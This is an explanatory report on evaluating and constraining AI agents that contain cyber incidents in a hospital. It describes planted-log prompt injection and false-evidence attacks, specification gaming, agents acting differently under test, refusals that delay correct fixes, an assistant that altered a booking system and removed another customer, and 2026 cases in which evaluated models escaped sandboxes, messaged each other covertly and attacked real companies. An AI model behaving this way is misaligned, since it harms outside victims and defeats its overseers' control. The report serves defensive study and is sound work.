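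In a replay, the team must hide from the agent anything people learned later, including the ticket's closing notes. A replay becomes less informative after the agent's first action. If the agent disconnects a laptop at 02:10 but the analysts in the real incident waited until 03:00, the old logs show 50 minutes of traffic that would not have occurred.

The third stage has a similar problem, since a computer that the agent proposed disconnecting keeps sending traffic. The stage's main advantage is that the alerts are new. Analysts should judge the alerts without seeing the agent's proposal, or it will influence their verdicts.

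In the fourth stage, testers plant instructions in the emails, files and logs that the agent reads. *OpenSec* (2026), a test of agents that respond to incidents, uses three levels of planted text: obvious commands, commands phrased to fit the security task, and complex commands that span several steps or languages. The hospital's testers should also flood the decision point with requests, and switch the agent off during an exercise to see whether the analysts can take over. The copy needs to be cut off from the internet and the hospital's real systems, since agents have broken into outside systems during cyber tests.

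ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that language-model agents may behave differently during evaluation, and recommend varying the test conditions, including the agent's level of autonomy, its tools and the presence of other agents. The hospital can also compare the agent's behaviour in the isolated copy with its behaviour in the third stage. If the agent is much more cautious in the copy than on similar live alerts, the results from the copy are a poor guide to its live behaviour.

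An agent should return to the second stage whenever it is given a new model, prompt or source of data. Elastic, which sells security software, says that agents in its own operations centre went from 60% to 92% correct verdicts, with no change of model, after it gave them more context, such as analysts' reasons for closing past cases. Faulty context could presumably reduce accuracy by a similar amount.

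### Five measures and how each can mislead

An agent that does nothing never breaks a prohibition but also never contains an attack, so the hospital has to judge agents on several measures together.

| Measure | What the hospital counts | How a bad system can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions allowed | Wrong disconnections that the enforcement point carried out | The agent does nothing |
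| Useful actions refused | Correct disconnections that the rules blocked | The rules permit everything |
| Time to containment | Minutes from the alert to the disconnection | The agent disconnects every computer with an alert |
| Approvals per day | Requests that a person had to review | The agent never has to ask |
| Obligations missed | Duties with no proof of completion by the deadline | The agent never acts, so few duties arise |

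Average time to containment can also hide failures, because it leaves out attacks that the agent never contained. If the agent contains five easy attacks in two minutes each and never contains five others, its average is two minutes. The hospital should instead report the share of all attacks that the agent contained within, say, ten minutes. It should also count useful actions that the agent never attempted, because the count of refusals leaves them out.

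*OpenSec* adds the share of containment actions that an agent took only after fetching trusted evidence about the target, which helps separate sound decisions from lucky ones. It also compares the number of wrong containment actions with the number of correct ones. In its trials of four leading models, with 40 simulated incidents each, every model identified the real threat when it acted, but the models showed too little restraint and also took wrong containment actions. A test that checked only whether they had found the attacker would have missed these errors.

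A single accuracy figure can be misleading. In a larger experiment, reported in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave agents 1,247 alerts to dismiss or pass to an analyst. Only 225 of the alerts came from an attack, so an agent that dismissed everything would have been right 82% of the time. Elastic's 92% is likewise hard to interpret without knowing how many of its alerts were real attacks.

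Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, with the same model and the same access to evidence. Each design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%. The agents often treated an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong. When their searches found no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Having an agent review its own work did not help. One such design corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 correct ones into errors.

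The researchers then built a system called AIDA, in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges between them. The judge requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs. That would rank it last if workload were the only measure, but nearly all the alerts it passed on were part of the attack.

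Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts they then scored it on, which probably raised its score. The attack alerts were also unusually easy to separate from the harmless ones. Two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A one-line script that forwarded every alert from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts, whereas AIDA missed seven. The script would be of little use on a network where failed web requests are usually innocent. Only two of the attack alerts concerned an intruder gaining higher privileges, so the experiment provides little evidence about the later and more dangerous part of an attack.

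### What 300 clean trials can prove

Suppose an agent completes 300 independent trials without a harmful action. If its true rate of harmful actions is p, the chance of a clean run is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^300 equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. For a clean run of n trials, the bound is roughly 3/n.

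An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day could therefore still cause about ten harmful ones a day, though the true number may be much lower, or even zero. The team would need about 3,000 clean trials to lower the bound to one a day, and more than a million to lower it to one a year. One harmful action among the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%, or 16 a day.

The bound applies only to the kind of case the team tested. If 4% of the hospital's alerts concern clinical machines, a random sample of 300 alerts includes about 12 such cases. Even if all 12 trials are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate for these cases is about 22%, so the team should test clinical cases separately and in much larger numbers.

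Collecting trials is slow in the final stage. If the hospital's 400 requests a day are spread evenly across its 5,000 computers, a group of 50 computers produces four requests a day, and 300 trials take 75 days. Replaying past incidents is faster, but the hospital may not have 300 different ones. If 200 of the 300 alerts come from the same harmless program, those 200 are in effect one trial.

An enforced limit reduces how much the team has to establish through trials. If the agent is capped at ten disconnections an hour, it cannot make more than 240 wrong ones in a day, whatever the model does. The team can confirm this by checking the counter and the enforcement point, and needs statistics only to estimate how many of those 240 would be mistakes.

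### Attackers who adapt

The calculation assumes that each trial is a separate draw from the cases the agent will meet in use. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing the cases, learning from each failure and repeating whatever works.

If one planted instruction in every thousand deceives the agent, a test with 300 random instructions has a 74% chance of finding none that work. An attacker with a copy of the same model could privately try 5,000 and would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker could then use that instruction against the hospital every time, and the agent's failure rate could rise from 0.1% on random instructions to close to 100%.

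Testers should therefore be free to adapt too. They can report how many hours of skilled work it took to deceive the agent, which is more informative than the percentage of attacks on a fixed list that failed. Even so, a failed attempt shows only that those testers could not deceive the agent in the time they had. The hospital should assume that somebody will eventually deceive the model, and should use the fourth stage mainly to find out how much damage a deceived agent can do under the rules.

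### IHMC's evidence

IHMC, which developed Luna and KAoS, never tested its approach in this way. It wrote in 2015 that it had not had the opportunity for robust experimental validation of its framework. Its researchers had observed ten teams at Tracer FIRE, a training exercise in responding to cyber incidents, and described nine strategies. These observations of how analysts work could help someone design a display or divide tasks between people and agents, but they do not show whether enforced policies prevent harm. Neither do the speeds that Bunch and colleagues reported for Luna in 2012.

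### Agents in a working operations centre

The best-documented trials of language-model agents in a working security operations centre come from one university. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes the first. Two researchers working as entry-level analysts handled eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with an agent, alternating which method came first. The agent searched logs, looked up addresses, identified the device and its owner, and drafted a report.

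The agent was faster on seven of the eight tickets, and the paper puts the average saving at about 40%. Adding up its published times gives a total saving of 36%. The order made a large difference:

| Order | Average time by hand | Average time with the agent | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand first (four tickets) | 15 min 54 s | 6 min 56 s | 56% |
| Agent first (four tickets) | 10 min 24 s | 9 min 59 s | 4% |

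Anyone handling a ticket for the second time already knew the answer. Comparing only the first attempts gives 15 minutes 54 seconds by hand and 9 minutes 59 seconds with the agent, a saving of 37%, but the two times come from different tickets. One ticket took longer with the agent because the researcher had to decode some data by hand. The test covered only eight tickets and the testers had built the tool, so the result suggests a real saving but does not measure it well.

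One of the paper's cases matters more for containment than the times. An alert reported a possible attack on a web server's database through a function called REVERSE. The agent judged the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the server. When the analyst told the agent to check the actual traffic, it found a request for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name. If the agent had been free to isolate servers, a rule that checked only the agent, the action and the class of machine would have allowed it to isolate this one by mistake.

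In the later study of 108 tickets, Banstola and colleagues measured the time from loading a ticket to closing it for the three analysts who used the agent most. The analysts' median times were 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes. Before the trial, the first analyst estimated that a usual ticket took about 15 minutes by hand, and the second estimated 10 to 20. The third estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so it is unclear whether that analyst saved any time. The researchers suggest an overall saving of 30% to 50%, but this is rough because the measured times include interruptions and the times by hand are guesses.

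The analysts barely used the agent until it began attaching screenshots of the pages it had consulted. In the last four weeks they used it on 48% of the centre's tickets, which is good evidence that they found it useful but does not measure its accuracy. In one report the agent named a suspicious web domain that appeared nowhere in its evidence, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where the domain had come from.

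In both studies the agent could only read data, so neither tested containment. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes a larger field study, in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts used it mostly to make sense of information, such as unfamiliar commands. The survey notes that adoption figures do not directly measure investigation quality.

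### Simulations and vendors' figures

Agents that take defensive action have mostly done so in simulations. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, finds a substantial group of studies set in simulated networks like those of the CAGE challenges, a series of competitions for automated defenders. In one study, a language-model agent matched the strongest entry in the second challenge without retraining, while that entry had learned by trial and error in such networks. But the score in a simulation reflects harms such as a nurse losing sight of eight patients only if the designer includes them.

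Some proposals have been tested even more lightly. Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, say their system recommends containment options that balance security against disruption. They evaluated it conceptually, with a minimal demonstration on login records. Kojukhov and Bovshover (2026), in *Agentic AI for Cybersecurity*, built a group of agents that decides whether the evidence justifies acting alone or calling a person. In tests on two standard intrusion datasets, not in live operations, the group raised fewer false alarms than a fixed procedure or a single agent.

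None of the university researchers was selling a product, but most tested systems they had built. The results for the five existing designs in Tsegai and colleagues' experiment are closer to an independent assessment, although the researchers also had a rival design. Elastic's figure is weaker evidence because the company built the agents, ran the centre and chose the measure. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests asking vendors for detection times, response times, and numbers of false alarms and missed attacks from operational use. A hospital could reasonably ask Elastic how many of the alerts its agents classified as harmless were real attacks.

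### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares the same agents on the same incidents with and without enforced policy, measuring both security and disruption. Such a comparison would test the central claim of policy-based governance, that external rules make agents safer without making them useless.

*SOCpilot* (2026) gives language models 200 incidents twice, once with operational rules in the prompt and once without. It counts serious violations in the response plans they propose, such as a missing containment step or an action without the required approval. The experiment does not enforce the rules or carry out the plans, so it cannot show how far an attack would have spread or how many people would have lost access to their computers. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) compares agents with and without enforcement, on both successful attacks and usefulness, but it uses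 mock tools and tasks from outside security operations.

A trial could test four versions of one agent on a copy of a hospital network: one without rules, one with rules in the prompt, one with enforced rules, and one with both. Each version would face the same real attacks, false alerts and planted instructions. Researchers would record the damage from the attacks and the hours of service lost to mistaken disconnections. They need both measurements because enforcement could reduce the lost hours while giving attackers more time.

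The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose enforcement cuts the share of incidents with a wrong disconnection from 10% to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 430 incidents for each version, whereas *OpenSec* used 40 for each model. Using the same incidents for every version might reduce the number needed somewhat.

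The gap partly reflects a division of labour. Researchers who build enforcement tools, such as Progent, have tended to test them on office tasks like banking and email, which have ready-made benchmarks. Those who work inside operations centres have given their agents read-only tools so that an experiment can't disconnect the centre's computers. A hospital that records its agent's actions without executing them could narrow the gap with little extra work by running each alert through the agent twice, with and without the rules, and publishing both sets of results.

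## Failures that rules do not prevent

An agent can pass every stage of testing, obey all six of the hospital's rules and still do harm. The decision point checks only whether a rule permits a request, not whether the alert behind the request is true or whether the action will do any good.

### Healthy machines and false evidence

An attacker could close the hospital's admissions desk without breaking into its computers, by making the logs suggest that ten of them are infected. The agent would request to disconnect those ten, the permission for office computers would apply, and the desk would be unable to admit anyone.

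Nguyen demonstrated something similar on a working security system whose language model could change firewall rules. Planted log content hijacked the system in three of eight scenarios, and in one of them the system blocked its own network gateway. None of the eight attacks succeeded once the system took the details of every action from trusted log fields rather than the model's free text. The rates mean little because Nguyen tested only one model on one installation, but the harm did reach the network equipment.

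In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues used only the access available to any member of the public to attack agents that diagnose and repair faults in IT systems. In about 90% of 180 trials, false information in the logs led the agent to propose or carry out a harmful repair, such as reverting to a software version with known flaws. Planted commands, tested separately, failed every time, and the agent often recognised them as hostile. A plausible but false explanation of an error worked far better because it supplied the cause and remedy the agent was looking for. Agents sometimes added true details, such as the software version in use, which would make the diagnosis more convincing to a human reviewer.

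Those trials used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old models. Newer models resist crude planted instructions. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports that such instructions did not get Gemini 4 to close any alerts, though it calls fixed strings of this kind a weak test. Gemini 4 instead judged the affected cases malicious, which is correct when the text comes from a real attack. This behavior also suggests that an attacker could get a healthy machine disconnected by planting obviously hostile text in its logs.

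Blocking an attack at the firewall does not keep the attacker's text away from the agent. SecurityWeek reported a demonstration by the security firm Tenet in which a security rule blocked and logged every hostile request. A coding agent later read the log and made a harmful change in nine out of ten attempts.

Planted text explains only part of why agents take wrong containment actions. In *OpenSec*'s simulations, the four models took at least one such action in 45% to 82.5% of incidents, while even the most effective kind of planted text steered them in only 15% to 25%. Depending on the model, they checked trusted evidence about the target before 38% to 54% of their containment actions.

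Legitimate activity can also mislead an agent. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent notices a mass renaming of files on an important server, mistakes it for ransomware and isolates the server. The renaming is part of an approved migration, and the isolation disrupts a service that customers use. Under the SecODD framework, an agent without a current record of planned changes may only advise.

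As in the procurement fraud, the audit record looks legitimate, so the hospital has to check outcomes instead. If technicians find nothing wrong with eight of the last ten computers the agent disconnected, and it disconnected all eight because of the same kind of log entry, someone should investigate that log before the agent acts on it again.

The hospital can also ask for evidence from two sources that an attacker would have to falsify separately, such as the laptop's own log and the network's record of its traffic. Before the agent reads a log entry, Pasquini and colleagues' defence masks the parts that an outsider could have written. In their tests this stopped the attacks without making the agents less useful, because an agent repairing a server rarely needs text that outsiders wrote. But a security agent often needs such text, since it cannot, for example, judge a phishing email without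 reading it.

Two accurate logs can support a false conclusion. If an attacker gets an uncompromised laptop to contact an address on the watchlist, both logs will record the contact accurately, which could wrongly suggest that the laptop is compromised.

### What the hourly cap saves and costs

The limit of ten disconnections an hour works however the attacker deceives the agent. At 20 disconnections a minute, an agent without a limit could take all 4,800 of the hospital's office computers offline in four hours. With the limit, it could take only 80 offline if the deception went unnoticed for an eight-hour night.

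A cap on the number of computers an agent can take offline doesn't control which ones it chooses. Losing ten laptops scattered across the hospital is a nuisance, but losing ten at the admissions desk could leave it with none. The hospital could also limit the agent to three computers an hour in any one department.

In a real outbreak the cap helps the attacker. Suppose malware has infected 20 office computers, the number doubles every 30 minutes, and the agent identifies every infected computer correctly. Without a cap, it disconnects all 20 in a minute and the outbreak is over. With the cap, it disconnects ten at the start of each hour and the rest go on spreading the malware:

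| Time | Infected and still online | After ten disconnections |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 10 |
| After 1 hour | 40 | 30 |
| After 2 hours | 120 | 110 |
| After 3 hours | 440 | 430 |

If the duty analyst approves the remaining disconnections after ten minutes, the cap has allowed the number of infected computers to grow from ten to about 13. Nearly all of the harm from the cap therefore occurs when nobody answers. The system should page the analyst when the agent has used five of its ten disconnections, and page someone else if the analyst does not reply.

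If an agent can disconnect only ten computers an hour without approval, an attacker who knows about the cap can use it up first. For example, if ten forged alerts cause the agent to reach the cap at 2:00 a.m., it cannot disconnect anything else without approval until 3:00, and the real attack can start at 2:05. A separate cap for each department would make this harder, but with 20 departments and ten disconnections each, a deceived agent could take 200 computers offline in an hour.

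### Keeping the rule and defeating its purpose

ASD's ACSC and its partners give an example of what they call specification gaming, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require restarts. The agent achieves the uptime its operators measured but leaves the system easier to attack.

The same failure could occur at the hospital. Suppose the hospital judges the agent by the number of unresolved alerts and lets it adjust detection rules that raise too many false alarms. The agent switches off the noisiest rule, as its permissions allow, and the weekly report shows the backlog falling from 400 alerts to 150. The warning sign is a figure that improves without a related change that explains it. Here the backlog shrinks although network traffic is the same as before and analysts are confirming fewer attacks.

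Cases outside the laboratory have begun to appear. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system so that it could reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved either step, and the assistant could not reverse the removal. An enforced rule against changing other people's bookings would have prevented the removal, but someone would have had to anticipate the need for that rule.

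An agent can also follow a rule such as "contain the infected machine" without stopping the infection from spreading. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes an exercise on a simulated network in which the first version of the blocking action cut a machine off from the rest of the network. This also stopped the machine's alerts, so the agent could no longer tell what was happening on it. When the defender turned machines off, their users turned them back on.

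Rules on results catch some of the failures that rules on actions miss. The hospital can require that no computer go more than 14 days without security updates, and have its inventory software check this separately. An agent may postpone an update, but if it never installs it, the check will reveal this within 14 days, whatever method the agent used to avoid it. It also helps to give the agent an acceptable way to fail. After its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI expanded the part of its training that rewards models for recognising an impossible task and stopping safely.

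None of this gives the hospital a complete list of the results it cares about. An analyst who reads a sample of the agent's finished work each week may notice a harmful shortcut that no measure covers.

### When no rule fits

Suppose a new kind of attack spreads through the hospital's 150 printers. Under default deny, the agent cannot disconnect any of them. Asking for approval does not help, because the hospital's rule on approved disconnections covers only computers; nobody thought to include printers. Until someone writes a new rule, staff have to unplug the printers by hand, which would take one person five hours at two minutes per printer. Under default allow, the agent would disconnect them all in less than eight minutes.

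The same default would let the agent disconnect the telephone exchange because of a false alert, and nobody would have rated that action beforehand. Suppose default deny delays one urgently needed action a year, the agent makes 200 other unlisted requests a year, and each delay or harmful action costs $100,000. Default allow is then cheaper only if fewer than one in 200 of those requests would do harm. Few hospitals could show this for actions they had never considered, and an attacker who deceives the agent will look for the most damaging unlisted action.

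Default deny is the better choice for containment, but refusals can also do harm. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, reports that the more common failures in IT operations are speeding up a bad fix and delaying a correct one, for instance through repeated refusals. It adds that attackers can plant documents to provoke such refusals.

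Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the company's responders first tried to defend it with a model from a leading US laboratory, but the model's safeguards on cybersecurity work got in their way. They switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The safeguards were the supplier's, not Hugging Face's own policy, but they hindered the responders as a rule written for other circumstances would.

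The hospital can prepare for this without listing every device. It can write one emergency permission for unlisted equipment, which needs two people's approval, allows only disconnections that staff can reverse, and expires after an hour. It can also keep a second model ready and test both on defensive tasks before an attack. Some actions will still fall outside the emergency permission, so somebody will have to decide under pressure if, for example, stopping the attack means permanently shutting down the printers' management server.

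### Boundaries that were not there

In 2026 several AI companies found that models being tested had entered real organisations' systems. The tests measured hacking ability, so the companies had switched off the usual safeguards and relied on isolation to keep the models away from real targets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most elaborate case. Each task required agents to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for the answers elsewhere. The test blocked direct internet access but let agents download software packages through an internal service. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent tried to reach the internet directly, was blocked, and then got out through a previously unknown flaw in the package service. Between 10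 and 13 July, agents used exposed passwords and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they ran code on 41 servers.

The agents used the package service to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant many of them to work separately. Many kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the right answer, on the false assumption that the grading software also checked their method.

OpenAI had warnings before the break-in. In late May an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, the security team repaired the package service, and testing resumed on 7 July. The agents found another way out the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. The company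 says that its monitors of the models' reasoning, which were not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed three cases in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, it found a fourth in records that the first search had missed. In all four, an outside partner had built the exercise, and the prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were within the exercise.

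- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped once it realised that the company was real. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode, the model usually continued, so the good ending may have been luck.

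By the time of its July report, Anthropic had reached two victims, and neither had noticed anything. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

Anthropic at first regarded its cases as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, which had apparently believed that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. It revised this view in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, and now thinks that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue and pursued the task recklessly. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real did not much change its behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous.

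A faulty boundary and a reckless model call for different remedies, and a network rule addresses only the boundary:

| Incident | How the models reached real systems | Would a correctly enforced ban on internet access have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four cases | A connection that a misconfiguration had left open | Yes |
| OpenAI's test | A flaw in a service that the agents were allowed to use | Only if it had also cut off the service's own internet connection |
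| UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 | Internet access that the testers had granted on purpose | No, because the test allowed internet access |

The last row comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In that test, the useful limit would have been a list of the systems the model could contact. A ban on internet access also does not prevent harm inside the network. OpenAI's agents took over the package service and gained control of one of the company's research clusters, both on OpenAI's own network.

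Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented its four cases, but it still wants its models to behave well when isolation fails. In one simulated exercise, its newer models took a severely harmful action in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Despite this improvement, a hospital could not rely on the models' behavior in place of isolation.

The hospital's agent also runs in an environment whose only way out is supposed to be the enforcement point. The prompt, the contract and the network diagram may all describe it that way and be wrong. A small program inside the environment should try to reach the internet and the clinical network every hour, and raise an alarm if it succeeds. That test would probably have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's cases. It would have missed the flaw in OpenAI's package service, because direct connections were correctly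 blocked there.

### Attacks on the policy system

The enforcement point holds the password for the network equipment and accepts requests from an agent that reads text written by attackers. This makes it a more valuable target for an intruder than any laptop the agent protects. OpenAI's technical report advises organisations to assume that capable models may attack the control system, and Kang and colleagues include the logs and safeguards among the targets.

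Mistakes can do the same damage. The six agencies warn that an outdated list of permitted actions can give an agent access that nobody intended. OpenAI notes that security gaps often come from several unrelated changes made over days or weeks. For example, a hospital administrator might decide in March that unclassified devices count as office equipment, to tidy up the inventory reports. In April a new infusion pump arrives and nobody classifies it. Neither event looks dangerous, but the agent can now disconnect the pump without asking.

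A fault in the policy system may stay hidden until the agent makes a request that should be refused, so the hospital can test the system with its own requests. Every five minutes, a test program could request to disconnect a dummy device that the inventory lists as clinical, which the system should refuse. It could then request to disconnect a dummy office computer, which the system should allow. If an intruder or a bad update switches off the prohibition, the hospital finds out within five minutes. The test would not reveal the misclassified pump, because the rules still work. To find that error, the program would have to compare the inventory with the purchasing records.

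OpenAI also recommends several controls that do not depend on one another. The hospital could set its network equipment to accept the enforcement point's password only for the office network, and keep a second password for clinical machines in a separate system that the duty analyst unlocks. An intruder who took over the enforcement point could still ignore the hourly cap and disconnect every office computer, but the patient monitors would stay online. For the same reason, Kang and colleagues want at least two independent ways to halt the agent.

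Two controls are not independent if the same text can make both fail. When Anthropic ran a new monitor on the records of its cases, the monitor missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the setting as a simulation. A monitor that checked only network connections would not have had that weakness.

An administrator who has both passwords, or a supplier whose software runs both systems, can still defeat the arrangement. A small hospital may have only one person who understands either system.

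### Limiting damage without correcting the reasoning

People who build policy systems, including Joshi and colleagues, reply that enforcement limits the effects of bad reasoning without having to correct it. *PocketAgents* (2026), which describes a library of small defensive agents, acknowledges that a crafted log entry could mislead an agent. But the misled agent can request only the actions on its list and, once a further check is in place, can target only machines that appear in the evidence.

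The reply is sound when the rules forbid the harmful action, every route to that action passes through the check, and the check does not rely on facts supplied by the agent. Under these conditions, a deceived agent that tries to delete the hospital's logs will fail, however convincing the deception was. The reply also works for office laptops, where the rules allow some wrong disconnections but keep them few and easy to reverse.

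Protection against forged evidence is weaker for clinical machines. The rules require an analyst's approval, but the analyst may be looking at the same evidence as the agent. Approval limits the damage only if the analyst has another source of information, such as a telephone call to the ward.

Rules that refuse harmful actions do not prevent harm that comes from doing nothing. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested planted log text on a small older model working as an analyst's assistant. The text succeeded in 26.6% of cases on average, and in 11.8% with the paper's strongest defence. Summaries were the most vulnerable. One kind of planted text led the model to omit or play down the attack in 96% of summaries, and in 38% with the strongest defence. A false summary requests no action, so the decision point has nothing to refuse. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* adds that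 attackers can send an agent on decoy investigations or prevent it from reaching any conclusion.

An obligation can cover part of this gap if something other than the agent triggers it. The hospital could require an analyst to review one in 20 of the alerts that the agent dismisses, with separate software choosing them at random. If the agent dismisses 400 alerts a day and each review takes three minutes, the analyst would spend an hour a day on reviews. A single attack that the agent wrongly dismissed would have only a 5% chance of review. If an attacker used the same deception on 20 alerts, an analyst would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one of them.
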